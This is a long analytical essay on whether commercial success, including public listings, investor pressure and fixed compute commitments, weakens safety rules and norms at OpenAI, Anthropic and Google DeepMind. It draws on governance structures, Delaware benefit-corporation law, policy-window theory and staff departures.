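# Does commercial success reduce the chance of setting special safety rules for AI companies?

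## The argument and its terms

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Anthropic's founders set it up as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Many of the people who built these organisations thought AI would need its own rules, stricter than those for other software. All three now sell mass-market products, and anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy shares in Anthropic since November 2026.

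Commercialisation is a company's growing dependence on product revenue, outside investors and eventually public shareholders. Some observers fear that it makes safety-motivated rules less likely. These are company rules or laws that aim to reduce harm from AI and are stricter than those an ordinary product would face. Examples include a company's decision to withhold any model that could help a novice make a pathogen, and a statute requiring developers to test their largest models before release. Norms also matter a great deal. They are the shared expectations, written or unwritten, about how people in a company or industry should act. There may be a window, a period in which people can set these rules and norms with acceptable political and economic consequences, and commercial success may be closing it.

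### Three companies, 2010 to 2026

DeepMind is the oldest of the three. Its founders started it in London in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and in 2023 Google merged it with the Google Brain team to form Google DeepMind. Since 2014 it has had a rich parent company and has not needed to seek outside investors, which makes it a useful comparison for the other two.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC*. It added a for-profit arm in 2019, and Microsoft has invested $13 billion since then, according to Verdict's *OpenAI submits confidential IPO filing, timing and terms undecided*. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In November 2023 its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. In 2025 OpenAI restructured the for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation.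 *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026 and filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, by which time ChatGPT carried advertisements.

Researchers who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. They worried that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic released its model Claude in early 2023. In May 2026 investors valued the company at $965 billion, more than OpenAI, and on 19 November 2026 it became the first frontier AI company to list its shares. OpenAI was still private, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) gave 2027 as OpenAI's reported target for listing.

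### Lambert's essay

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, set out the argument in October 2024 in *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects. At the time, senior people were leaving OpenAI, the press was reporting that the company would drop nonprofit control, and California's governor had just vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large models.

Lambert writes that safety advocates believe AI is different from earlier technologies and needs much stronger controls. He takes this belief to be sincere, though he notes that it is also good marketing. Until ChatGPT took off, he writes, the belief was visible in how the leading laboratories made decisions, organised themselves and designed products. He put the cost of the next models on the order of $100 billion and saw only two ways to fund them. A laboratory can look normal to traditional investors, for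 instance by listing its shares, or it can belong to a company that already has the money. Either way, its safety testing and priorities become more like those of big technology firms. He attributes this change to capital costs and says that the culture itself had not changed. He concludes that "the opportunity window to define 'different' rules for AI is slipping" as the companies become more normal.

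He does not welcome this. He calls safety culture central to a beneficial rollout of AI, and expects control by very large for-profit companies to repeat most of the familiar harms of today's internet. OpenAI's nonprofit board made the company less predictable, and he thinks some unpredictability may have been necessary. But he also thinks making ChatGPT or Gemini safer does more good than building a perfectly safe system that nobody uses. Every group that breaks away to start again needs longer to catch up. So a safety researcher might do best to stay put, or even join Google, and accept less influence than before.

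One of Lambert's forecasts has already failed. He doubted that Anthropic could thrive alone and thought that laboratories other than OpenAI would probably end up inside larger companies, but Anthropic went public instead. But going public was the other of the two routes he had described, and the $107 billion Anthropic raised is close to the figure he had named, so his premise about capital has held up better than the forecast he based on it.

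Lambert says less about law. He uses "rules" for both legislation and the way companies govern themselves, and he never explains how a company's need for money would change a legislator's mind. He attributes the veto of SB 1047 mainly to messy politics and says most people did not care about the bill, neither of which has much to do with how commercial the companies had become. He also agrees with the governor's stated reasoning that rules should address how people use a model before they restrict how developers train it.

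### Five links and a reply

Spelled out, the argument has five links.

1. Frontier models cost more to train than donations or early sales can cover, so the companies need outside capital.
2. Investors gain control over the company, or its leaders start to anticipate what investors want.
3. Norms change inside the firm, and promises from the early years weaken. If this goes on long enough the result is mission drift, the gradual replacement of an organisation's founding purpose by financial aims.
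4. Lawmakers come to see an ordinary industry, with jobs, exports and lobbyists, and treat it like one.
5. Customers, suppliers, lenders and shareholders build their plans on the industry as it stands, so the cost of reversing course rises every year.

In *What AI companies can do today to help*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, fills in two of the steps in the argument. He disclosed there that his wife worked at Anthropic and held equity in it and in OpenAI. On investor control, he points out that shareholders of a standard corporation can replace the board, which can replace the chief executive, and that someone could sue such a company for holding back a profitable but dangerous model. In his sketch of how company norms might become law, leading companies promise not to release systems they cannot show to be safe, newer companies feel soft pressure to do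 the same, and governments eventually write similar principles into regulation. If law develops this way, a company that abandons its promises also removes a step towards legislation.

But someone can accept the first three links and reject the fourth, on the grounds that the more a company behaves like any other business, the less people will trust it to police itself, which strengthens the case for a statute.

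The reply to the whole argument is that profit pays for safety research and for deploying safer systems usefully, while a cautious company that runs out of money can't set norms for others. Karnofsky accepts much of this. He wants careful companies to succeed at fundraising and recruiting and to stay capable of building leading systems, and he describes them as walking a tightrope between success and caution. He adds that if safety measures win a company good press or good recruits, enough people must care about AI risk to reward them, which he considers a big deal. Lambert makes a similar point with the remark about the safe system that nobody uses. The reply's weakness is that customers pay for only some kinds of safety. A model that follows instructions and avoids abusive language sells better, but Karnofsky doubts that this is enough to address the graver risks he worries about.

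### Two models of a window

The word "window" can stand for two different ideas. One comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, who described a "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a technology's early years, people can change its course easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

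Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out to be mistaken. Genus and Stirling list what raises it, namely heavy capital spending, long lead times, large units and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Collingridge found these in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Competition makes the problem worse, because rivals stop exploring alternatives and work on improving the one path they share. Frontier AI fits this description rather well, since it depends on giant data centres and a few companies are racing to develop it. Collingridge thought society could still act after a technology's early stages. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring those with low fixed costs, and continuing to scrutinise entrenched technologies.

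The historical record is also more encouraging than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, by the environmental law professor Edward Parson, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. He found that advocates of control often lose the first round or two, but that growth then helps them because more cars or factories make the damage harder to deny. Cars, for example, were cleaned up after millions of dirty ones were already on the road. Parson also counts the safety record of nuclear power, Collingridge's prime example, as a success. There were few facilities, the operators were competent and dread was widespread, so strict control met little political opposition. He considers AI a hard case because the term covers so many activities that a rule can easily miss its target. Frontier training is perhaps closer to nuclear power than AI in general is,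 since few companies can afford it. Parson considers late control good enough only where the damage done in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

The other idea comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) described three more or less independent streams in politics. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises them as problems that the public or officials recognise, proposals that experts develop, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when the three meet. A crisis can bring them together, as can a policy entrepreneur, someone who invests time and resources in getting an idea adopted. The window soon shuts, and those who miss it must "bide their time until the next opportunity comes along" (Kingdon, quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy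 Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*).

Kingdon's windows reopen, and much of the policy work happens between them. The extracts in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* describe this process, which he called "softening up": specialists float ideas, legislators introduce bills, critics respond, and drafts are revised, sometimes for years. On this view, even a vetoed bill like SB 1047 may be useful preparation. One weakness of the model is that its users apply the same words in different senses, a complaint that DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis take seriously in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. The model is also easy to apply in hindsight, since anyone can claim after a law has passed that a window must have been open.

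The two models predict different outcomes when an AI system causes serious harm that everyone can trace to it. On Collingridge's model, the accident supplies the missing knowledge, but only once the technology is entrenched, so rules should be slow and expensive, and weaker the later the accident comes. On Kingdon's model, the size of the industry matters less than whether a proposal is ready and politicians are willing. If both conditions are met, a strict law can pass quickly even at a late date; otherwise, attention moves on. Thomas Birkland's research on such events, which Signé cites, found that accidents do not automatically open a policy window. It depends on whether the public already cared about the subject, how clear the cause was, and whether organised groups were ready to press for action. A late accident is therefore most informative when a worked-out proposal already exists,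 because if nobody had a proposal and no rules follow, the outcome fits both models.

The two claims can also both be true, since one is about cost and the other about attention. Lambert's conclusion then follows only if the cost of strict rules rises too fast for later bursts of attention to overcome. Commercial success also affects attention. Signé cites work by Khanal and colleagues that describes the big technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs", able to steer which problems get noticed, offer their own platforms as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape regulation to their own advantage.

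Growth also creates opposition. Khaleej Times suggested that widespread scepticism about data centres had arguably made AI a factor in the Democratic victory in the November 2026 midterm elections. A podcast note on radio.dk, apparently by Lambert himself, similarly argues that timing turned the top laboratories' safety culture, which was no secret, into a national issue in the uproar over Jacob Coxon, a departing Anthropic researcher. This seems much closer to Kingdon's account than to the idea of a closing window. However, people who oppose data centres do not necessarily support safety rules. In a study by Schiff that Signé cites, public attention to AI on social media influenced Congress when people discussed economics but not when they discussed ethics.

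### Evidence for and against each link

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Costly restraint is a delay or limit on a model that a company accepts even though it loses revenue or time as a result.

| Link | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital need | Companies raise sums that only the largest investors or public markets can supply | A company stays at the frontier on grants, modest sales or much cheaper training |
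| Investor control | Directors reverse a safety decision after investors object | Directors whom investors cannot remove overrule them on something expensive |
| Norms and promises | Safety teams lose budget or authority, or a safety framework gets weaker as the pressure for revenue grows | Budgets keep pace with the company, promises survive, and there are cases of costly restraint |
| Treatment as an ordinary industry | Lawmakers reject special duties for AI and give jobs, growth or competitiveness as the reason | Legislatures pass binding duties for frontier models after the companies have become large |
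| Cost of reversal | The same proposal meets more resistance, or needs more exemptions, each time it returns | Similar rules become easier to pass or cheaper to obey as the industry grows |

The claim that AI companies need capital is the closest to settled. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it planned to spend about $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI filed confidentially for IPO as rivals race to market*. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion. Four such quarters would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the amount due, and Anthropic has other expenses to cover. Customers may eventually provide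 some of the money that investors provide now, which would weaken the argument's second link but leave the company just as commercial.

Investor control is harder to observe than formal powers, which are public, because a chief executive who anticipates what shareholders want gives them no reason to object. At Anthropic, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, has the formal power to elect four of the seven directors. When OpenAI announced its filing, it said that some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company", according to Verdict. OpenAI evidently expects public shareholders to constrain it, but it did not say what those things were, and they may have nothing to do with safety.

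When a company's norms or promises weaken, the cause is hard to identify. It might loosen its safety framework because investors pressed it to, because a rival had already done so, or because its researchers now think a danger is smaller than they had feared. Google DeepMind is a useful comparison because it doesn't have to raise money as some of its rivals do. If it loosens its promises at the same time and in the same way as those rivals, competition explains the change better than investor pressure does. To judge whether founding norms have survived, Karnofsky suggests asking whether a wish for commercial success alone could equally justify a decision that the company presents as good for humanity. If it could, the decision is weak evidence that the norms have survived. Restraint that hurts the company commercially is therefore stronger evidence than a growing safety budget.

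Testing the links about law and reversal requires comparisons over time, which are rarely clean because a bill that returns is seldom identical to the one that failed. It is easier to identify who would lose from a strict rule. According to an estimate in Khaleej Times, index-tracking funds may buy up to 30 percent of the shares in Anthropic's offering by the end of 2026. The savers behind those funds would then have a stake in the company, whether or not they have an opinion about AI. In Parson's example of cars, there were also owners and shareholders, and governments still regulated exhaust fumes.

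## How outside investment changes who controls an AI company

Investors usually control a company through their votes, but Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote its founders, and OpenAI's investors do not appoint its directors. Both companies also depend on suppliers, lenders and employees who own shares, so outside money can still limit what they do.

### From training costs to fixed bills

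A frontier AI company pays for a model long before the model earns anything. It needs data centres full of specialised chips to train the model and then run it for customers, and it has to reserve this computing capacity early. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, so it has to guess demand more than a year in advance. Guessing too high leaves it paying for idle machines, while a shortage means turning customers away or buying capacity at short notice. Anthropic guessed too low in the third quarter of 2026 and bought $5 billion of short-term computing, at much higher prices than in its long contracts.

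Suppliers take a risk too by building the data centres, and long contracts with minimum payments pass much of that risk to the customer. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) puts Anthropic's minimum payments at $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes this money even if it doesn't use the capacity, and it can cancel only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract.

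Anthropic's revenue now has to grow on schedule to cover its fixed costs. Under a deal from March 2026, it may cover part of its lease payments by issuing the chip designer Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, a form of debt that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85 percent of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. So if Anthropic held back a model for safety reasons and lost enough revenue to miss those conditions, it would pay more interest and its existing shareholders could own less of the company.

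AI companies still need capital for some time after they succeed, because serving more customers takes more computing. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, yet it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Its purchase commitments, excluding leases, had reached about $314 billion by then, up from $55 billion at the end of 2025.

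### Does Anthropic's cash make it independent?

These figures come from Anthropic's prospectus, or Form S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic published it with many blanks on 26 October 2026 and filled in most of them on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

On 30 September, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Of its $895 billion in commitments, $69.8 billion is due in the first year, equal to about 53 percent of those holdings. If the payments are spread evenly, they come to about $8 billion every six weeks.

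Judging by its cash, Anthropic can easily afford a short delay in releasing a new model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the company's prospectus in his newsletter thezvi, notes that it had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion. If it held back a model for six weeks, it would owe its suppliers about $8 billion over that time, or 6 percent of its cash, and would keep earning money from the models it already sells. Even if every customer stopped paying for those six weeks, it would still have well over $100 billion.

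Anthropic's losses are also less alarming than they look, because most of them are accounting charges that used no cash. The company reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but about $94.3 billion of that came from a rise in the value of its convertible notes, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The notes became worth more as Anthropic's valuation rose, and accountants record that increase as a loss. The third-quarter operating loss also includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit that quarter.

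Infobae reports that Anthropic owes about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. If that total includes the first year's $69.8 billion, the bills after September 2027 average about $116 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at about $68 billion a year. Anthropic had expected its stock market listing to raise about $85 billion after fees, at the middle of its price range, and it eventually raised $107 billion before any costs. Together with its cash, that would pay roughly half of what it owes by the end of 2030. The rest has to come from customers or from new investors and lenders.

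Anthropic may not have to spend all of this money, because about $213.8 billion of the commitments depend on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, or come with a right to terminate. For example, it can leave its contract with SpaceX's AI unit on 90 days' notice from March. However, the $895 billion excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion for chips from Google and AMD, because those deals have no fixed price. By 10 November, when Anthropic amended the prospectus again, the total had risen to $900.9 billion.

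With this financial cushion, Anthropic can therefore delay a model by weeks or months, but it cannot stop growing for years. If it concluded that the next generation of models was too dangerous to sell, it would still owe money for the data centres it had reserved to run them. Anthropic argues that money from the listing could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources of funding. This is plausible, since a company with cash can refuse a bad loan. But Anthropic has largely used its better access to money to sign more contracts, and each one makes it more expensive to change plans later.

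### What Delaware law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must weigh shareholders' interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated public benefit is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The original 2021 charter used slightly different wording, referring to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", as quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog (2026).

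The law does not specify how much weight each interest should get. Under section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, directors meet their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve it. They may give up profit to make a model safer. They may also decide that humanity benefits most if the company releases the model now and earns more money, and a court would probably accept that too. Public benefit corporation status protects directors who want to put safety first but doesn't require them to.

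Under Section 367, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must together own at least 2 percent of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, a 2 percent stake cost about $19 billion. Now that the shares trade publicly, $2 million is enough, or about a millionth of the company. Listing has therefore made it much easier to sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting the mission. It has also made it easier to sue them for neglecting profit, and I expect most people who buy shares to care more about profit.

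People harmed by an AI system cannot sue under this law unless they own enough shares. They can still sue the company for their injuries, as they could any other company, and several families have brought wrongful death suits against OpenAI.

### OpenAI: legal power and its limits

Until 2025, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the for-profit company beneath it and had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. In November 2023 they fired Altman, saying he had lost their confidence. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable equity, then pressed the board to take him back, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board gave in and reinstated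 him after five days, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned.

Microsoft and the other investors had no vote on any of this, but they did not need one. The staff could leave, possibly for Microsoft, and OpenAI would have been worth very little without its researchers. The employees also had financial reasons to want the company to keep its value. Even if investors cannot remove a board, it may be unable to act against them when the staff share their interests.

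The crisis is weaker evidence that investors block safety measures. The press reported that safety concerns were part of the reason for Altman's firing, but former directors later testified that he had misled them, which would be grounds for dismissal at any company.

OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the new public benefit corporation, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, allowed the restructuring with conditions. Delaware's attorney general announced that on safety and security matters the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the ordinary rule for public benefit corporations, under which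 directors can weigh the mission against those interests.

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, doubts that the new arrangement solves the old problem. He told Gioino that Altman chose the current board, and nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are unlikely to start another fight soon. But Fried thinks that a governance structure has to work for decades, under successors who may get on less well, and that they would be no more constrained than the directors were in 2023. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the terms if its structure made it hard to list at a good price. If they agreed, investors would have weakened a safety-motivated rule without voting on the change.

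Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued to hold the company to its founding purpose. Witnesses at the trial testified about Altman's dealings with the old board. A federal jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026, which left the restructured company intact. For now, the attorneys general look like the outsiders best placed to enforce OpenAI's mission.

### Anthropic: five classes of shares

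In 2023 Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that the arrangement insulates the trustees from any financial interest in the company. Anthropic later added a special share for its founders. Its prospectus describes five classes of shares in all, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains.

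| Class | Holder | Financial stake | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share, 49.9% of general votes in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of general votes |
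| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain special matters only |

Holders of Class A and Class F shares elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of that vote, so the founders can fill all three seats even if every public shareholder objects. They can also block a takeover. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can decide how to use the share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Each founder also owns about 3.2 percent of Class A shares after the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Those shares bring the founders' combined vote to about 61 percent.

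Anthropic added the founders' share after its first confidential draft, in which the trust's power over the board was the main protection for the mission, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The share has no expiry date. If the founders cannot agree, it votes in proportion to everyone else's shares. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the share will disappear once most of the founders have gone, and that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it slower for a hostile buyer to replace them.

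The trust chooses most of the board, but it cannot dismiss the chief executive, as an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 for *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The directors it elects could presumably do so, but they would face the same problem as OpenAI's board if the staff rebelled. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a similar crisis there. Some board decisions also need more than a simple majority, so four directors out of seven may not be enough.

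Under the original terms of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a supermajority of shareholders could change or end the trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley et al., 2023), whose authors helped design the trust, presents this as a safeguard for shareholders and says that the required supermajority grows over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The post also notes that groups of large, long-standing shareholders could enforce the trust agreement, though its author was unsure what that meant in practice.

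The listing seems to have changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, reads the prospectus as now letting the founders do so together with the employees, whose Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. If he is right, insiders have gained much of the power that outside investors used to have. This makes it harder for investors to take control, but it also means that the people the trust is supposed to watch can help remove it.

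### Google DeepMind: control by a listed parent

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's publicly traded parent company. Alphabet's leaders control DeepMind's budget and can decide which of its models to release. Alphabet is an ordinary Delaware corporation, so its directors don't have to balance profit against a public benefit, and no trust or foundation elects them. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure to gain more independence, and that Google had turned them down.

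Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also have control, because their shares carry ten votes each and together give them a majority of Alphabet's votes. Public investors therefore cannot outvote them, just as they cannot outvote Anthropic's founders. If DeepMind's researchers and Alphabet disagreed about the safety of a profitable model, no body outside Alphabet's normal management would have a formal right to decide in the researchers' favour. In that respect Google DeepMind has the weakest formal protection of the three, although it has the least need for new investors.

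### Was Lambert right about Anthropic?

Lambert doubted in 2024 that Anthropic could thrive on its own, and he had good reasons. TIME reported that year that the company had raised $7 billion in the previous 12 months, mostly from Amazon and Google, and would need more. Anthropic was competing with companies that could pay for data centres out of their own profits.

His forecast was wrong about both sales and ownership. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and its biggest partners hold shares that carry almost no votes.

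Anthropic depends on Amazon and Google. In 2025, 47 percent of its revenue came through their cloud platforms, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, a Bulgarian report based on Reuters. Both companies also supply Anthropic with computing, own part of it and sell competing models. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom were among the partners in a $26 billion private share sale alongside the listing. Google also depends on Anthropic, since it would lose a customer worth at least $121 billion if Anthropic failed. Still, a supplier that also sells a company's product and finances its leases can influence that company without a seat on its board.

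It is also unclear how long Anthropic can thrive without new capital. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expects it to be profitable for a quarter or two and then return to losses. Mowshowitz already considers it profitable in the ways that matter most. They disagree mainly about how fast computing costs will grow compared with sales, and neither has seen how the company copes with a year of weak demand.

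### Does founder control protect the mission?

Anthropic defends its structure by arguing that the founders understand the mission and need room to pursue it. The prospectus calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns investors that the company may make decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This warning gives the company some legal protection, because shareholders who bought with notice of it will find it harder to complain later. Founder control also prevents shareholders from influencing the chief executive through the board, as Karnofsky described.

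Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, object to letting self-appointed "mission guardians" override investors, arguing that these guardians can harm investors and still fail to protect the mission. Their first example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted an independent board that could overrule it on social questions. In 2021 that board refused to renew the licence of Ben & Jerry's Israeli licensee. Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the following months, then overrode the board and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell there. It later spun off its ice cream business. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors who tried to remove Altman lost their seats and he kept his.

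The evidence is limited. By Gioino's count, only three companies have ever had such guardians, and one of them is an ice cream maker. Some of the safety researchers who left OpenAI went to Anthropic, so their departure did not simply reduce the industry's safety work. But Fried and Reiter also note that when Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left OpenAI to start their own companies, neither copied its structure, although both had seen it from the inside.

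Fried preferred Anthropic's design because a supermajority of investors could end the trust, and the trustees, knowing this, would avoid going too far. However, he and Reiter wrote before the founders' share became public. If the founders and employees can now overrule the trust, investors restrain it much less, and Fried's main reason for preferring the design no longer applies.

Shareholders sometimes ask a company for more caution, although they mostly want it to earn more, so losing their restraint on founders may not matter much to someone who cares only about safety. At Meta, whose founder Mark Zuckerberg controls the vote, activist shareholders spent years trying to raise the issue of children's safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Founder control lets founders act on their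 own views, so shareholders who see a danger the founders have missed cannot force them to deal with it.

Anthropic's founders also each hold shares worth tens of billions of dollars, and each planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the offering, valued at the middle of its price range. They have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, which reduces their personal incentive, though they may still want to have more to give away. The trustees have no such stake, so they are better placed to judge a costly safety decision impartially, but the founders may be able to overrule them with enough support from employees.

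## Safety staff, budgets and dissent inside AI companies

In November 2023 OpenAI's staff settled the dispute over Sam Altman's firing even though they had no formal vote, and Anthropic has since given its employees some formal power through Class E shares. Whether safety norms last therefore depends partly on what employees believe and whether their companies reward them for acting on those beliefs.

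### How a growing company passes on its norms

If a company doubles its staff in a year, half its employees at the end of that year never saw how it used to work. They learn its norms by watching whom it hires and promotes, which teams get computing power and what happens to colleagues who object.

Hiring can spread a norm between companies as well as within one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is Amodei's account of his own company, and this kind of pressure works only while good candidates care about safety and have several offers.

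Promotions show employees what kind of work leads to authority. If a company promotes people who ship products but not people who delay launches, ambitious staff will notice, whatever its published policy. Computing power matters because a safety team without it can write papers but can't run large experiments on the newest models. Managers allocate computing power constantly, so their choices reveal priorities more often than a policy the company revises once a year.

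How a company treats employees who object affects whether others object later. Dismissing one of them can keep many others from speaking up, even if the company had a good reason.

### From Google's ethics team to OpenAI's contracts

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, lost her job after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Two months later Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had been searching her own messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had moved confidential files out of the company.

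These dismissals came two years before ChatGPT, so the race to sell chatbots can't explain them. Google was already a large and profitable public company. Its conduct fits the idea that ordinary commercial firms are less tolerant of criticism of their products than research laboratories are, although one dispute isn't enough to establish this.

OpenAI made the most specific promise about safety resources. In July 2023 it created a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. Alignment means making AI systems act as their makers intend, and the team was to find ways of doing this for systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. That amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the team's promised share would fall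 to 2 percent.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never delivered the 20 percent it had promised. Leike resigned that month and said that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left too, and OpenAI broke up the team and reassigned its members. Leike joined Anthropic, where he continued the same kind of research.

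Vox then revealed that former employees had said so little because OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that spring, refused, although he said the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise and let Kokotajlo keep his shares. Anthropic had a milder version of the problem. One of its co-founders acknowledged in July 2024 that some severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

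### Departures and closed teams in 2025 and 2026

digidai's *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a critical history of the company on a personal blog, collects the reasons that several people gave for leaving. Kokotajlo had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle very capable AI responsibly. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for such systems, left in October 2024 because he thought his research would have more impact outside. These are quite different reasons, since Brundage's would make sense even at a company whose norms had not changed. In January 2025 Steven Adler, another OpenAI safety researcher, announced that he had left and said the pace of AI development terrified him, a complaint about the whole industry. At least seven researchers went to Meta's new superintelligence laboratory that summer, which looks more like ordinary competition for talent.

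Several more people left within a few weeks in early 2026. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, 2026) cites ten current and former employees who said that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to the models behind ChatGPT. Senior staff left as a result. This is good evidence that commercial pressure changed how OpenAI used its resources, but the work that lost resources was long-term research in general, and only some of it concerned safety.

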